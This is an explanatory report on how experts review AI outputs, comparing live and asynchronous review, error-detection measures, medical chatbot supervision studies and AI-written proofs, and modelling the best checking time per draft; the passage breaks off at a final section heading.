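# Expert review of AI outputs: live and asynchronous review, and the effect of time pressure on judgement

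## What expert review of AI outputs involves and where time enters

In expert review of AI outputs, a person qualified in a field judges whether an AI system's output is correct, or good enough to use. For example, a physician might read a language model's draft reply to a patient, a programmer might read a coding agent's pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code), or a mathematician might check a proof. Some organisations use review to stop errors before anyone relies on the output, and others use it to measure how good the AI system is. Review is useful for either purpose only if the expert finds the errors in the output, which takes time.

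Reviewers struggle to find that time because AI systems write much faster than people can check. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, draws on an industry panel to describe the effect on offices. Someone who knows how to prompt a model can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even in a field they know little about. A domain expert asked for a "sanity check" then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. By Tate and Yang's account, the reviewer's share of the effort that goes into a document has risen from about 20% to more than 80%. Some reviewers cope by approving work without checking it fully. Others burn out and leave, and the juniors who replace them may trust AI text more and sign it off faster.

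Those percentages are estimates in an opinion article; nobody timed the work. But the squeeze doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a draft takes half an hour and a proper check takes four hours, one busy writer keeps eight reviewers occupied. In software, where the records are public, much of the checking leaves no trace at all. By the count in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents had no recorded review, other agents alone reviewed 23%, and a human visibly took part in 16%. (A maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment, so the share that nobody read is probably smaller than 61%.)

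### Three jobs that share one name

"Review" covers three different jobs, and haste does not harm them equally.

In verification, the expert decides whether an output is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set people this job with answers to reading questions and with short programs. (RLHF is a way of training a model on human approval.)

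In rubric grading, the expert scores the output against a written list of requirements decided beforehand, for example, that a memo cites the regulation in force or that a spreadsheet's totals reconcile. The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard exam questions, use a scoring guideline of this kind, but they apply it to submitted questions rather than AI outputs.

In a comparison, the expert sees two or more outputs and picks the best. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses this method. Experts from the relevant occupation received a request, its reference files and unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human professionals, and ranked the work. They considered structure, style, format and appearance as well as correctness. The preferred output can still be wrong if the others are worse.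 *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the value of AI work against the human work from GDPval, notes that a comparison shows only relative quality and that the human work may have flaws of its own. It adds a rubric so that judgements still rest on the task's requirements when the human work is flawed.

Verification is the review task most vulnerable to time pressure. An expert can reject an output after finding one serious error, but can know that it has none only after checking everywhere one could be. Reviewers who run out of time partway have often found nothing, and to anyone else their unfinished check looks the same as a complete one. Rubric graders have a list of what to check, and any item they skip stays blank. Comparison can tolerate some skimming when one output is plainly worse, though a reviewer can see good layout at a glance and may miss a wrong formula. This ranking is inferred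 from how the tasks are structured, not from an experiment that tested all three under the same time limit.

Claims in AI text take longer to trace to their sources. A search engine returns separate sources, each with a visible origin. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) point out in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* that a language model blends its material into coherent and authoritative prose, which makes it hard to trace a single claim to anything a reader can check. Omissions are even harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of studies of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, observes that a clinician can correct a wrong sentence on the page but has to notice a missing one unprompted. In a study of notes made by speech recognition, human reviewers missed some clinically significant errors but still reduced them from 63.6% to 7.8%.

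### Live and asynchronous review

In live (synchronous) review, the expert judges the AI's work or conversation while it is under way, at the pace of the exchange. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 academic researchers doing this. Each spent half an hour on a real research task with a chatbot, thinking aloud, and decided after each answer whether to check it or move on. In asynchronous review, the expert judges a finished output later, at a time and pace they choose, though there may be a deadline.

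Asynchronous review can be quick and isn't necessarily thorough, as physicians' handling of patient messages suggests. At UC San Diego Health, an AI draft typically appears within a minute of a patient's message arriving, and the physician opens both when convenient. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used the system's access log to measure the time from selecting a message to starting a reply. The median was about 31 seconds, up from 26 before the drafts were introduced, and that includes reading both the patient's message and the draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports timings from a Dutch academic hospital. When clinicians there kept a good part of the draft, the median was 53 seconds to the start of the reply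 and about two and a half minutes in all. Some of the checking no doubt happens during editing, but the reviews still took only minutes, even though nobody was waiting on the line.

Asynchronous review frees the reviewer from the pace of a live exchange, but it doesn't remove time pressure. A reviewer is under time pressure whenever they have, or feel they have, less time than the task needs. A full inbox can cause this, as can a time limit, meaning a fixed maximum number of minutes per output.

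### Four quantities that people call speed

When a manager says that review is "too slow" or "rushed", the complaint may concern any of four things.

One is active review time, the minutes an expert spends examining an output. Practice varies enormously:

- three minutes to judge an answer, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues;
- five minutes in the review rules of *Humanity's Last Exam*, which excuse reviewers from checking an answer that would take longer to solve;
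- over an hour per comparison, on average, in the benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues.

Time also enters through the deadline. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) collects software organisations' expectations, which vary widely. Google asks for feedback within 24 working hours, while Linux contributors are told that a response may take more than a week in busy periods. A reviewer could spend six hours or ten seconds on a review and still meet a 24-hour deadline.

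Outputs also spend time in a queue before anyone reviews them. The length of the review session matters too, because attention declines over time. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024), a guide to code review, advises keeping a review meeting under two hours, ideally to one, and spreading anything longer over several days. An expert who gives each output a generous ten minutes will have worked for five hours after thirty outputs. The deadlines and the meeting rule come from practice with human-written code and apply to AI outputs only by analogy.

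Meta (2022) measures two of these quantities separately in its own code review. "Time In Review" is the hours a change waits for a reviewer to act, and "Eyeball Time" is how long reviewers spend looking at it. The company wanted to reduce Time In Review, and monitored Eyeball Time in case people began approving changes without reading them. The two can change independently. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at Meta on changes sent to a whole team, where each member could leave the work to the others. Naming one person as reviewer cut Time In Review by 11.6%, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed.

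Conversely, reviews can take longer to arrive while reviewers pay less attention. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. The median time from the opening of a request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. From the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest, their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, and they approved more. Yu and colleagues interpreted this as longer queues with less active inspection. That inference is reasonable but not secure, because they had no direct record of time spent reading and the agents' code may have improved.

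Elapsed time is misleading in other ways too. *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), from LinearB, a company that sells software-delivery metrics, gives review times at the 75th percentile. Pull requests written with AI assistance waited 496 minutes for a reviewer, compared with 201 for unassisted ones, but then cleared review in 194 minutes, compared with 252, despite being much larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one firm, reports nearly the opposite pattern. With size, author and month held constant, most of the extra delay for AI-authored changes came after the first human review, and the wait for a reviewer added little. The single-firm study has better controls, but the times in both sources include nights and the hours authors spend reworking the code, so neither shows how carefully reviewers examined it.

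### Missed errors, false alarms and the detection rate

To find out whether a faster review is a worse one, somebody has to count its mistakes, and there are two kinds. A missed error is a wrong output, or an error within one, that the reviewer approves. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects. Suppose an expert reviews 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Expert approves | Expert rejects | Total |
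|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 6 (missed errors) | 14 (errors caught) | 20 |
| Output is right | 72 | 8 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false alarm rate is 10%, because the reviewer rejects 8 of the 80 good outputs. Overall the expert is right on 86 of the 100 outputs, but a colleague who approves everything unread is right on 80, with a detection rate of zero. When errors are rare, overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches them. The detection rate is also misleading on its own, since a reviewer who rejects every output catches all 20 errors but also rejects 80 good outputs.

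The term "false positive" can mean opposite things in different papers. Wen and colleagues use it for a missed error, because their positive verdict is "this output is correct". In a radiology paper, the positive verdict is usually "there is something wrong here", so a false positive is a false alarm.

How often reviewers catch errors also depends on what counts as catching one. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), a digest of a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, but 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the errors adequately. Some had evidently edited a draft without correcting the mistake.

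### Why agreement is not accuracy

Counting reviewers' mistakes requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Often nobody knows, so organisations check whether reviewers agree with one another instead. This is a poor substitute, because two people who approve everything agree perfectly but detect no errors, and two hurried experts who both skip an appendix will both miss any error in it.

Agreement between reviewers puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, because when two reviewers give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), five specialists judged whether reported problems in a set of old COBOL programs were genuine. On the 18 findings that all five decided, any two of them agreed 61% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than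 chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.13. The specialists were unanimous on six findings, which, given the 61% figure, implies that they split three to two on eleven of the other twelve. Even if the majority was right every time, the average specialist was right on only about 74% of the findings. Some of the disagreement arose because the specialists differed over which behaviour of the old programs a new specification should keep, and more time per finding would not have resolved that. Taste has a similar effect when experts compare outputs, and the experts in GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time.

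The known right answers used to test a review have to come from outside that review. They can come from a slower review, as with the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, for which three to five people had decided the correct choice with no time limit. They can also come from automatic tests, such as the about 34 unit tests (small checks of a program's behaviour) that came with each of their programming problems. The organiser can also place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs.

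All of these have limits. Tests check only what their writers thought of, and an expert may want more. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers would not have merged many of those that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. Written answer keys can be wrong. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), researchers closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. An expert who rejected an AI output that matched one of those answers would be counted as having raised a false alarm.

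## Choosing between live and asynchronous review

Live review lets an expert interrupt the AI system while it works, whereas asynchronous review lets the expert reread the finished output, look things up and come back to it the next morning. Which of these matters more depends on the task. The form of review also determines who sets the pace and whether the expert can question the AI.

| | Live review | Asynchronous review |
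|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | The conversation or the running task | The reviewer, within any deadline |
| Questions to the AI | Possible for a reviewer who takes part, but not for a silent observer | Possible if the reviewer can reopen the session, at the cost of another round of review |
| Checking sources | Only what fits between one turn and the next | As much as the reviewer's time allows |
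| Stopping harm | As it happens, or just before | Only if nothing takes effect until the reviewer approves |
| Tasks it suits | Chats with patients or customers, AI agents acting on live systems | Proofs, contracts, code changes, long reports |

Live reviewers have to keep pace with the exchange, so they can't go back over a hard passage without missing the next one, and they can't skip an easy one to save time. They also can't always ask questions. The academics whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed could ask follow-up questions whenever they liked because they were using the chatbot themselves, but a physician silently monitoring a patient's chat would have to interrupt the conversation to ask one.

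Asynchronous review can also prevent harm if the output is held until someone approves it. A drafted reply doesn't reach the patient until the physician sends it, and a pull request doesn't change the main code until someone merges it. But reviewing a conversation afterwards can't prevent harm done during it, such as when a chatbot frightens a patient or fails to send someone with chest pain to hospital. Asynchronous review also can't prevent harm caused by the wait for approval.

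Live review therefore suits work where the AI's words or actions take effect at once and an expert can recognise a serious error on sight, while asynchronous review suits outputs whose errors an expert has to search for. This is inferred from how the tasks work, not from a trial. Some jobs, such as a medical consultation, involve both kinds of work. The consultation starts with a long, mostly low-risk interview and ends with a diagnosis and plan, which carry more risk. One solution is to let the AI conduct the interview alone and hold back everything else until a physician has approved it.

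### A physician signs off afterwards

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested that arrangement with g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). g-AMIE interviews a patient by text about symptoms and history. It may not offer a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test or other step tailored to the patient. A second AI component checks every reply for such advice and rewrites any reply that contains it. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and the next steps. The patient sees the message only if a physician approves it.

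The physician works in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten practising doctors. The interview transcript is on the left, the note is in the middle, and the draft message is on the right. The note has the four sections that physicians use in their own records: what the patient reports, objective findings, assessment and plan. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, and finishes by sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

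The experiment used 60 simulated cases. Actors played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers, like g-AMIE, were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then oversaw the cases. They didn't know who had conducted each interview and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. Nineteen other physicians rated the results, including the notes before and after editing.

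Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study, so the two times were not measured in the same experiment. Physicians seldom consult by text, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be quite different. In the g-AMIE experiment, g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to oversee than the human interviewers' cases, probably because its notes were wordier.

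The overseeing physicians approved g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without changes, in 93.3% of cases. They edited a good deal, and believed that about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across g-AMIE and the two groups of human interviewers, had a clinically significant reason for a change. But their edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, left it about as good in 43 and made it worse in 13. Their edits improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often, in 12 of the 60 cases from early-career physicians and 10 of the 60 from nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

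Part of the explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were already mostly right. By an automated rating, its first choice was correct in 81.7% of cases, and its list included the correct diagnosis in 91.7%. When diagnoses are already that accurate, even arbitrary changes will make them worse on average. Vedadi and colleagues raise this possibility, describing it as regression towards the mean.

The overseers and the raters may also have had different situations in mind. In interviews, overseers asked for the cockpit to show whether a case came from an emergency department or a family practice, since the right note depends on it. They described editing for the patient, the next clinician and whoever handles billing, all at once. Nobody had trained them for the task, and they found the editing mentally demanding.

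Having a physician sign each message made someone accountable for it but didn't reliably improve the care. In the researchers' reading of the edits, the overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. They improved its follow-up recommendations but tended to make its choice of tests worse. The independent raters judged that the overseer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

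One of g-AMIE's notes missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as a less likely diagnosis. The note is internally consistent, so a physician who reads only the note has no reason to object. To catch the error, an asynchronous reviewer has to go back to the transcript, which takes up some of the time the note was supposed to save.

The experiment had no arm with live supervision, so it can't show whether a physician watching the interviews would have caught more or fewer errors than the overseers did. The researchers argue against live supervision on staffing grounds, because the AI can talk to patients only when a clinician is free to watch.

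### A physician watches the conversation

AMIE's first study with real patients used live supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients at a Boston practice who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version told patients which diagnoses were possible, in tentative terms and as something to discuss with their clinician. A physician who read the transcript the next day could not have stopped a bad suggestion from reaching the patient.

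Seven internists took turns as supervisors. Each watched a patient's screen over a video call, with their own camera and microphone off, for the whole of the conversation. They had instructions to break in for any of four reasons:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- significant emotional distress caused by the exchange with the AI;
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement;
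- a request from the patient to stop.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to answer concerns and correct any errors. This debriefing gave live reviewers some of the advantages of asynchronous review, because a supervisor who noticed a harmless mistake could let the chat continue, think about the mistake and correct it a few minutes later.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They commented to a patient three times, either during the chat or at its end. In the first case, they asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In the second, they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, they corrected AMIE for saying that an operation was still to come when the patient had already had it.

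Zero stops in 100 conversations is somewhat reassuring, but by the usual statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. The study also excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint and anyone who needed emergency care, and the patients knew that a physician was watching. After the first ten patients, the team paused to read the transcripts and check that supervision was working, and it made no changes. The most important limitation is that nobody knows how many dangerous moments the 100 conversations contained, so the study can't show what share of them the supervisors would have caught.

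A panel of physicians later read the same conversations and scored them against standard rubrics. They judged that AMIE had taken an inadequate past medical history in two cases, family history in four and medication history in one. These gaps aren't necessarily errors that the live supervisors missed, because the supervisors were there for safety, while the panel was there to grade.

Live supervision took a lot of physician time, because one internist had to attend to every chat from start to finish and to the debriefing after it. Supervisors reported that conversations with older patients often ran long because of slow typing, long medication lists and complicated histories. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7% of enrolled patients dropped out because of device problems. Brodeur and colleagues regard continuous supervision as a gold standard for safety but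 acknowledge that it is resource-intensive.

The same study's asynchronous step was less dependable. The clinician due to see the patient was supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read either. The transcripts had to go through secure storage and then out by email, which took time. Some clinicians also disliked getting the material outside their usual preparation time, since it made them review the same patient twice. Unlike live supervision, where the supervisor is present by design, an asynchronous review can fail to happen, so an organisation that relies on one needs to record whether it did.

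Alan, a French health company, uses an arrangement between the two forms for its chatbot Mo. Vedadi and colleagues report that Alan assigns every conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over the conversation, and at the end reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. The 15-minute limit gives the doctor time to finish another task or look up a drug interaction, but it is too long if a patient can read a dangerous reply and act on it before the doctor responds. The arrangement still requires a doctor to be on duty whenever patients are chatting.

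### Proofs that took longer to judge

Mathematics is nearly the opposite case. A wrong proof does no immediate harm, and an expert may need days to find the flaw. The First Proof challenges show how verdicts on AI-written proofs can change as checking continues.

In the first round, in February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave everyone about a week to try them with AI. They released their own solutions at the deadline and left the public to judge the AI attempts. OpenAI posted its proofs within minutes. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the company's chief scientist said he and his colleagues believed six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. By the time the magazine went to press, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the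 six.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. Within six days of posting its proofs, it had changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community. It still believed that at least five others had a high chance of being correct.

This is a documented reversal after longer public examination, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The early verdict was OpenAI's opinion of its own work, and the company doesn't say whether an outside expert had approved that proof. The later readers also had the organisers' commentary as well as more time, and the commentary may have shown them where to look.

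Google DeepMind's entry came closer to being a test of an expert verdict. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, asked outside mathematicians to judge the proofs written by their AI agent, Aletheia. For problem 8, three specialists in symplectic geometry, the problem's field, judged the proof correct before the deadline. Then a mathematician inside the company expressed doubts, and the team asked for more opinions. In the end, five of seven experts considered the proof correct and two considered it incomplete.

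The extra examination weakened the early verdict but didn't overturn it. None of the seven experts found an error in the argument. Most thought parts of two steps were vague, and they disagreed about whether the missing detail was minor. Feng and colleagues had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions, and the experts understood that standard differently, so more hours with the proof might not have settled their disagreement.

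The case also shows how easily a small panel can look unanimous. If three of those seven experts had been picked at random, there was a two in seven chance that all three would have approved the proof. If the company had stopped at its first three experts, it would have recorded unanimous approval.

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers replaced open discussion with something like the refereeing at a mathematics journal. Thirty specialists graded 39 solutions from four AI systems to ten new problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. Most of the refereeing took place in person, at a two-day meeting at Harvard. It still counts as asynchronous review because each referee had to reach their own judgement, although they could ask one another to clarify a mathematical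 point.

The referees wrote two or three reports on each of the 39 solutions, which makes 78 to 117 reports in total, or three to four per referee. If they finished at the meeting, each referee had roughly half to three-quarters of a working day per solution, which could be up to 12 pages long.

The organisers also gave the referees a practical test for the distinction that had divided Aletheia's judges. A referee who found a gap had to ask whether a mathematician in the field could repair it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. If so, the solution needed only minor revisions and could pass; otherwise it needed major revisions. A test like this can reduce disagreement without making the review longer.

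A quick look at an AI proof can mislead. The referees reported that the solutions tended to work through routine parts in meticulous detail and pass over the hardest steps, sometimes with a remark that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". Some cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them. Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, without mentioning it. A referee has to open the cited paper to catch a false citation, and has to know the literature or search it to catch an uncredited source. A live reviewer can rarely make either check before the next step arrives.

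### Whether it helps to question the AI

An expert who can question the AI might find a gap that is hard to see in the finished text. The two companies in the first round of First Proof differed on this. For some problems, OpenAI asked its model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it, so that the reasoning would be easier to check. Feng and colleagues asked Aletheia no questions, even about points they didn't understand.

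Feng and colleagues reasoned that an expert's question can help the AI. The expert has to know where a proof is weak to ask about that point, and the question shows the AI where to work. The AI may then repair the argument, so that the expert approves a better proof than the one the AI first wrote. That is fine for a mathematician who wants a correct proof, but a test of the AI's ability would then partly measure the expert's skill. Feng and colleagues suggest that such exchanges could be acceptable if the whole transcript is public and observers agree that the human contributed no mathematical ideas.

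Neither company compared verdicts reached with questions to verdicts reached without them, so their experience doesn't show whether questioning makes experts more accurate.

It matters what the expert asks. Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's working notes from the clinic conversations and found that its confidence grew as a conversation went on, whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right. They didn't test asking the system how sure it is, but on this evidence its answer would be a poor guide to whether its diagnoses are right. They also doubt that showing physicians the AI's reasoning would, by itself, improve the physicians' diagnoses.

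In medicine, it may be more useful to question the patient. One of the three remarks in the clinic study was a supervisor's question about symptoms, and the answer ruled out an emergency that the transcript had left open. The physicians who oversaw g-AMIE couldn't question patients. They could send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, and in interviews several wanted more options, including calling the patient. Vedadi and colleagues think the overseers might have made different decisions if they could have contacted patients. If so, some of the weakness of asynchronous review in that experiment came from the interface, and an option to call the patient might remove it.

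### Form and minutes change together

Comparing the two AMIE studies doesn't show which form of supervision works better, because too much else differs between them. One used actors and the other real patients. The underlying models came from different generations, g-AMIE was forbidden to mention diagnoses, and its overseers edited documents while the clinic's supervisors watched for danger. The two rounds of First Proof are also hard to compare, because the second introduced new problems and newer AI systems as well as formal referees.

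Even in a cleaner comparison, changing the form of review would usually change active review time too. Live reviewers have as long as the conversation lasts, while asynchronous reviewers choose how long to spend, which may be half a day on a proof or half a minute on a message to a patient. If a hospital moves from live supervision to sign-off afterwards and its physicians start to miss more errors, the cause may be that they can no longer question the patient, or that they now spend four minutes on a case that used to take twenty. The first problem calls for a way to reach the patient, and the second for a longer slot in the schedule. The hospital could learn which remedy it needs only from an experiment that gave live and asynchronous reviewers the same outputs and the same number of minutes.

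## Deciding how long to check each output

Organisers usually have to set a schedule before anyone has run such an experiment. They can use a simple model to make a first estimate of how many minutes to spend checking each output. Its inputs are how often the AI is wrong, how long an expert takes to find an error, how long the repair takes, and how much work a missed error causes later. The model comes from the wartime search for submarines. The results below are worked examples, not measurements of experts checking AI outputs.

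### How the chance of finding an error grows

During the Second World War, a research group led by Philip Morse studied how the US Navy could best use its planes and ships to find enemy submarines. Morse's *Search Theory* (1974) starts from a person who scans an area in a series of quick glances. Each glance has a small chance, g, of revealing the target. If the glances are independent, the chance of missing the target n times in a row is (1 − g)^n, which is very close to e^(−ng) when g is small. For someone who glances at a steady rate, the chance of finding the target within V minutes is therefore

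s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/k)

If k is the mean number of minutes an expert takes to find an error that is present in an output, the expert has a 63% chance of finding it within k minutes, 86% within 2k and 95% within 3k. The chance of finding the error therefore rises most in the early minutes.

Morse's example is a person looking for one book on unsorted shelves. People scan 100 to 200 books a minute, so at the slower rate a bookcase of 500 books has a k of five minutes. Someone who checked each book once at that rate, without overlooking any, would be sure to find the right one within five minutes, while someone who glanced around would have a 63% chance. Real searches fall between the two, and Morse expected most to be closer to haphazard because people drift from their plan. A reviewer who ticks off every figure in a table should do better than the formula predicts, and one who skims back and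 forth should come close to it.

Koopman (1957) used this curve to work out how to distribute a limited amount of searching. Industrial engineers similarly calculated the working speed for factory inspectors that best balanced the cost of time against the cost of errors, as *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* recounts. In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, applies the same mathematics to a person checking an AI draft.

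### The best checking time

Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, R the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds, and c the minutes of work that a missed error causes later, for whoever has to deal with it. If the reviewer checks for V minutes, the expected total cost of a draft, in minutes, is

V + q · s(V) · R + q · (1 − s(V)) · c

These terms are the checking, the repairs and the damage from missed errors.

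Finding an error saves c − R minutes. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is q · e^(−V/k). If there is one, the reviewer finds it at a rate of 1/k per minute. A little more checking therefore saves q · e^(−V/k) · (c − R)/k minutes for every minute it takes. It is worth carrying on until that figure falls to one, which happens at

V* = k · ln(q(c − R)/k)

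If q(c − R)/k is less than one, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best checking time is zero.

Lijo's example values are k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes. If an AI makes an error in 10% of its drafts (q = 0.1), q(c − R)/k is 11.8 and V* is 5 × ln 11.8, or about 12.3 minutes.

| Minutes of checking per draft | Detection rate | Missed errors per 100 drafts | Expected total cost per draft (minutes) |
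|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 45% | 5.5 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 70% | 3.0 | 24.8 |
| 12.3 | 92% | 0.85 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.18 | 22.1 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 31.1 |

With these values, a three-minute limit nearly doubles the total time spent on each draft, to 36.4 minutes. That is more than the total when reviewers take half an hour to check it. The review department won't see this in its own records, because its reviewers spend only three minutes on checking and about half a minute on repairs. Whoever has to deal with the missed errors spends the other 33 minutes.

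An organisation that has little idea how long a missed error takes to put right can still work out the repair time below which a shorter check saves time overall. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost. Compared with 12.3 minutes of checking, a three-minute limit saves about 9.8 minutes of checking and repairs per draft but lets through 4.6 more errors per 100 drafts. Dividing 9.8 by 0.046 gives a break-even figure of about three and a half hours, so the three-minute limit is better only if a missed error takes less time than that to put right. Most managers can say whether their errors do, even if they can't give an exact time.

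Another reason rough guesses at q and c are good enough is that both are inside the logarithm, so doubling either adds only about three and a half minutes to the best checking time. Raising c tenfold, to 6,000 minutes, increases the best time from 12.3 to 23.9 minutes. Lowering c to 60 minutes reduces it to zero, so the reviewer might as well send the draft without reading it.

A reviewer who follows the formula stops when the chance of an unfound error has fallen to k/(c − R), here 0.85%, regardless of the AI's error rate, q. If q falls from 10% to 2%, the best checking time drops to 4.3 minutes, but 0.85 errors per 100 drafts still get through. As Lijo points out, a better model shortens the work without reducing the errors left in the finished drafts. Readers see fewer errors only once q falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

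Making errors easier to find helps both the reviewer and the reader. If links to sources or automatic tests halved k to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time would fall to 7.9 minutes and the total time per draft to 11.4 minutes. Missed errors would halve to 0.42 per 100 drafts.

Checking outputs also limits how much time the AI can save. In GDPval, an expert needed about 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an attempt at it. Lijo calculates that reviewing every output would cap the speed-up from using GPT-5 at about 3.6 times, even if every draft was good enough to use.

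The formula counts a minute of an expert's time as one minute, but when other outputs are waiting, each minute of checking delays them too. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this delay to the formula. The more delay each minute causes, the less time reviewers should spend on each draft and the more drafts they should leave unchecked. In the example, if each minute of checking counts as two once the delay to other work is included, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 8.9 minutes and missed errors double to 1.7 per 100. A busy department that checks for less time isn't necessarily being careless, although its manager should be able to put a figure on the effect of the delay.

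### What too much trust costs

Reviewers decide how long to check based on how often they think the AI is wrong, and they may be mistaken. If a reviewer thinks the AI makes errors in 1% of drafts when the true figure is 10%, the formula gives a checking time of about 50 seconds per draft. At that speed the reviewer misses 8.5 errors per 100 drafts, compared with 0.85 for a reviewer who knows the true rate. The mistaken reviewer finishes each draft 12.3 minutes sooner, partly because they find fewer errors to repair, but the total loss per draft, including the loss from missed errors, rises from 18.3 to 51.8 minutes. A department that measures only speed would rate the mistaken reviewer higher.

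Lijo shows that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided they still check a little. In the example, underestimating the rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per draft, while overestimating it tenfold loses only 7.0. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate therefore loses less time by guessing high.

The exact loss depends on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower, and chooses the best checking time for that belief, will check for the same time or less. The reviewer will therefore miss at least as many errors.

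Lijo tested this on AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewers were copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 that could look up the true value of each of nine figures in an AI-written brief. When 30% of briefs contained a wrong figure, reviewers told the rate was 3% looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than reviewers who knew the true rate. The misinformed reviewers let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, while the others let none through.

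A suggestive result for people comes from an experiment in which consultants solved a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who worked without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes, while those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. By Lijo's calculation, the AI was worth using on that problem only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have sensibly judged that a wrong answer in an experiment would do little harm. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

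An organisation that wants to stop checking needs good evidence that the error rate is low enough, which in the example means below 0.85%. To show this with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. (The number of drafts needed is about three divided by the threshold.) The reviewers would also have to check thoroughly, since a hurried reviewer can easily pass 352 drafts without finding anything.

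### Sharing a fixed number of minutes

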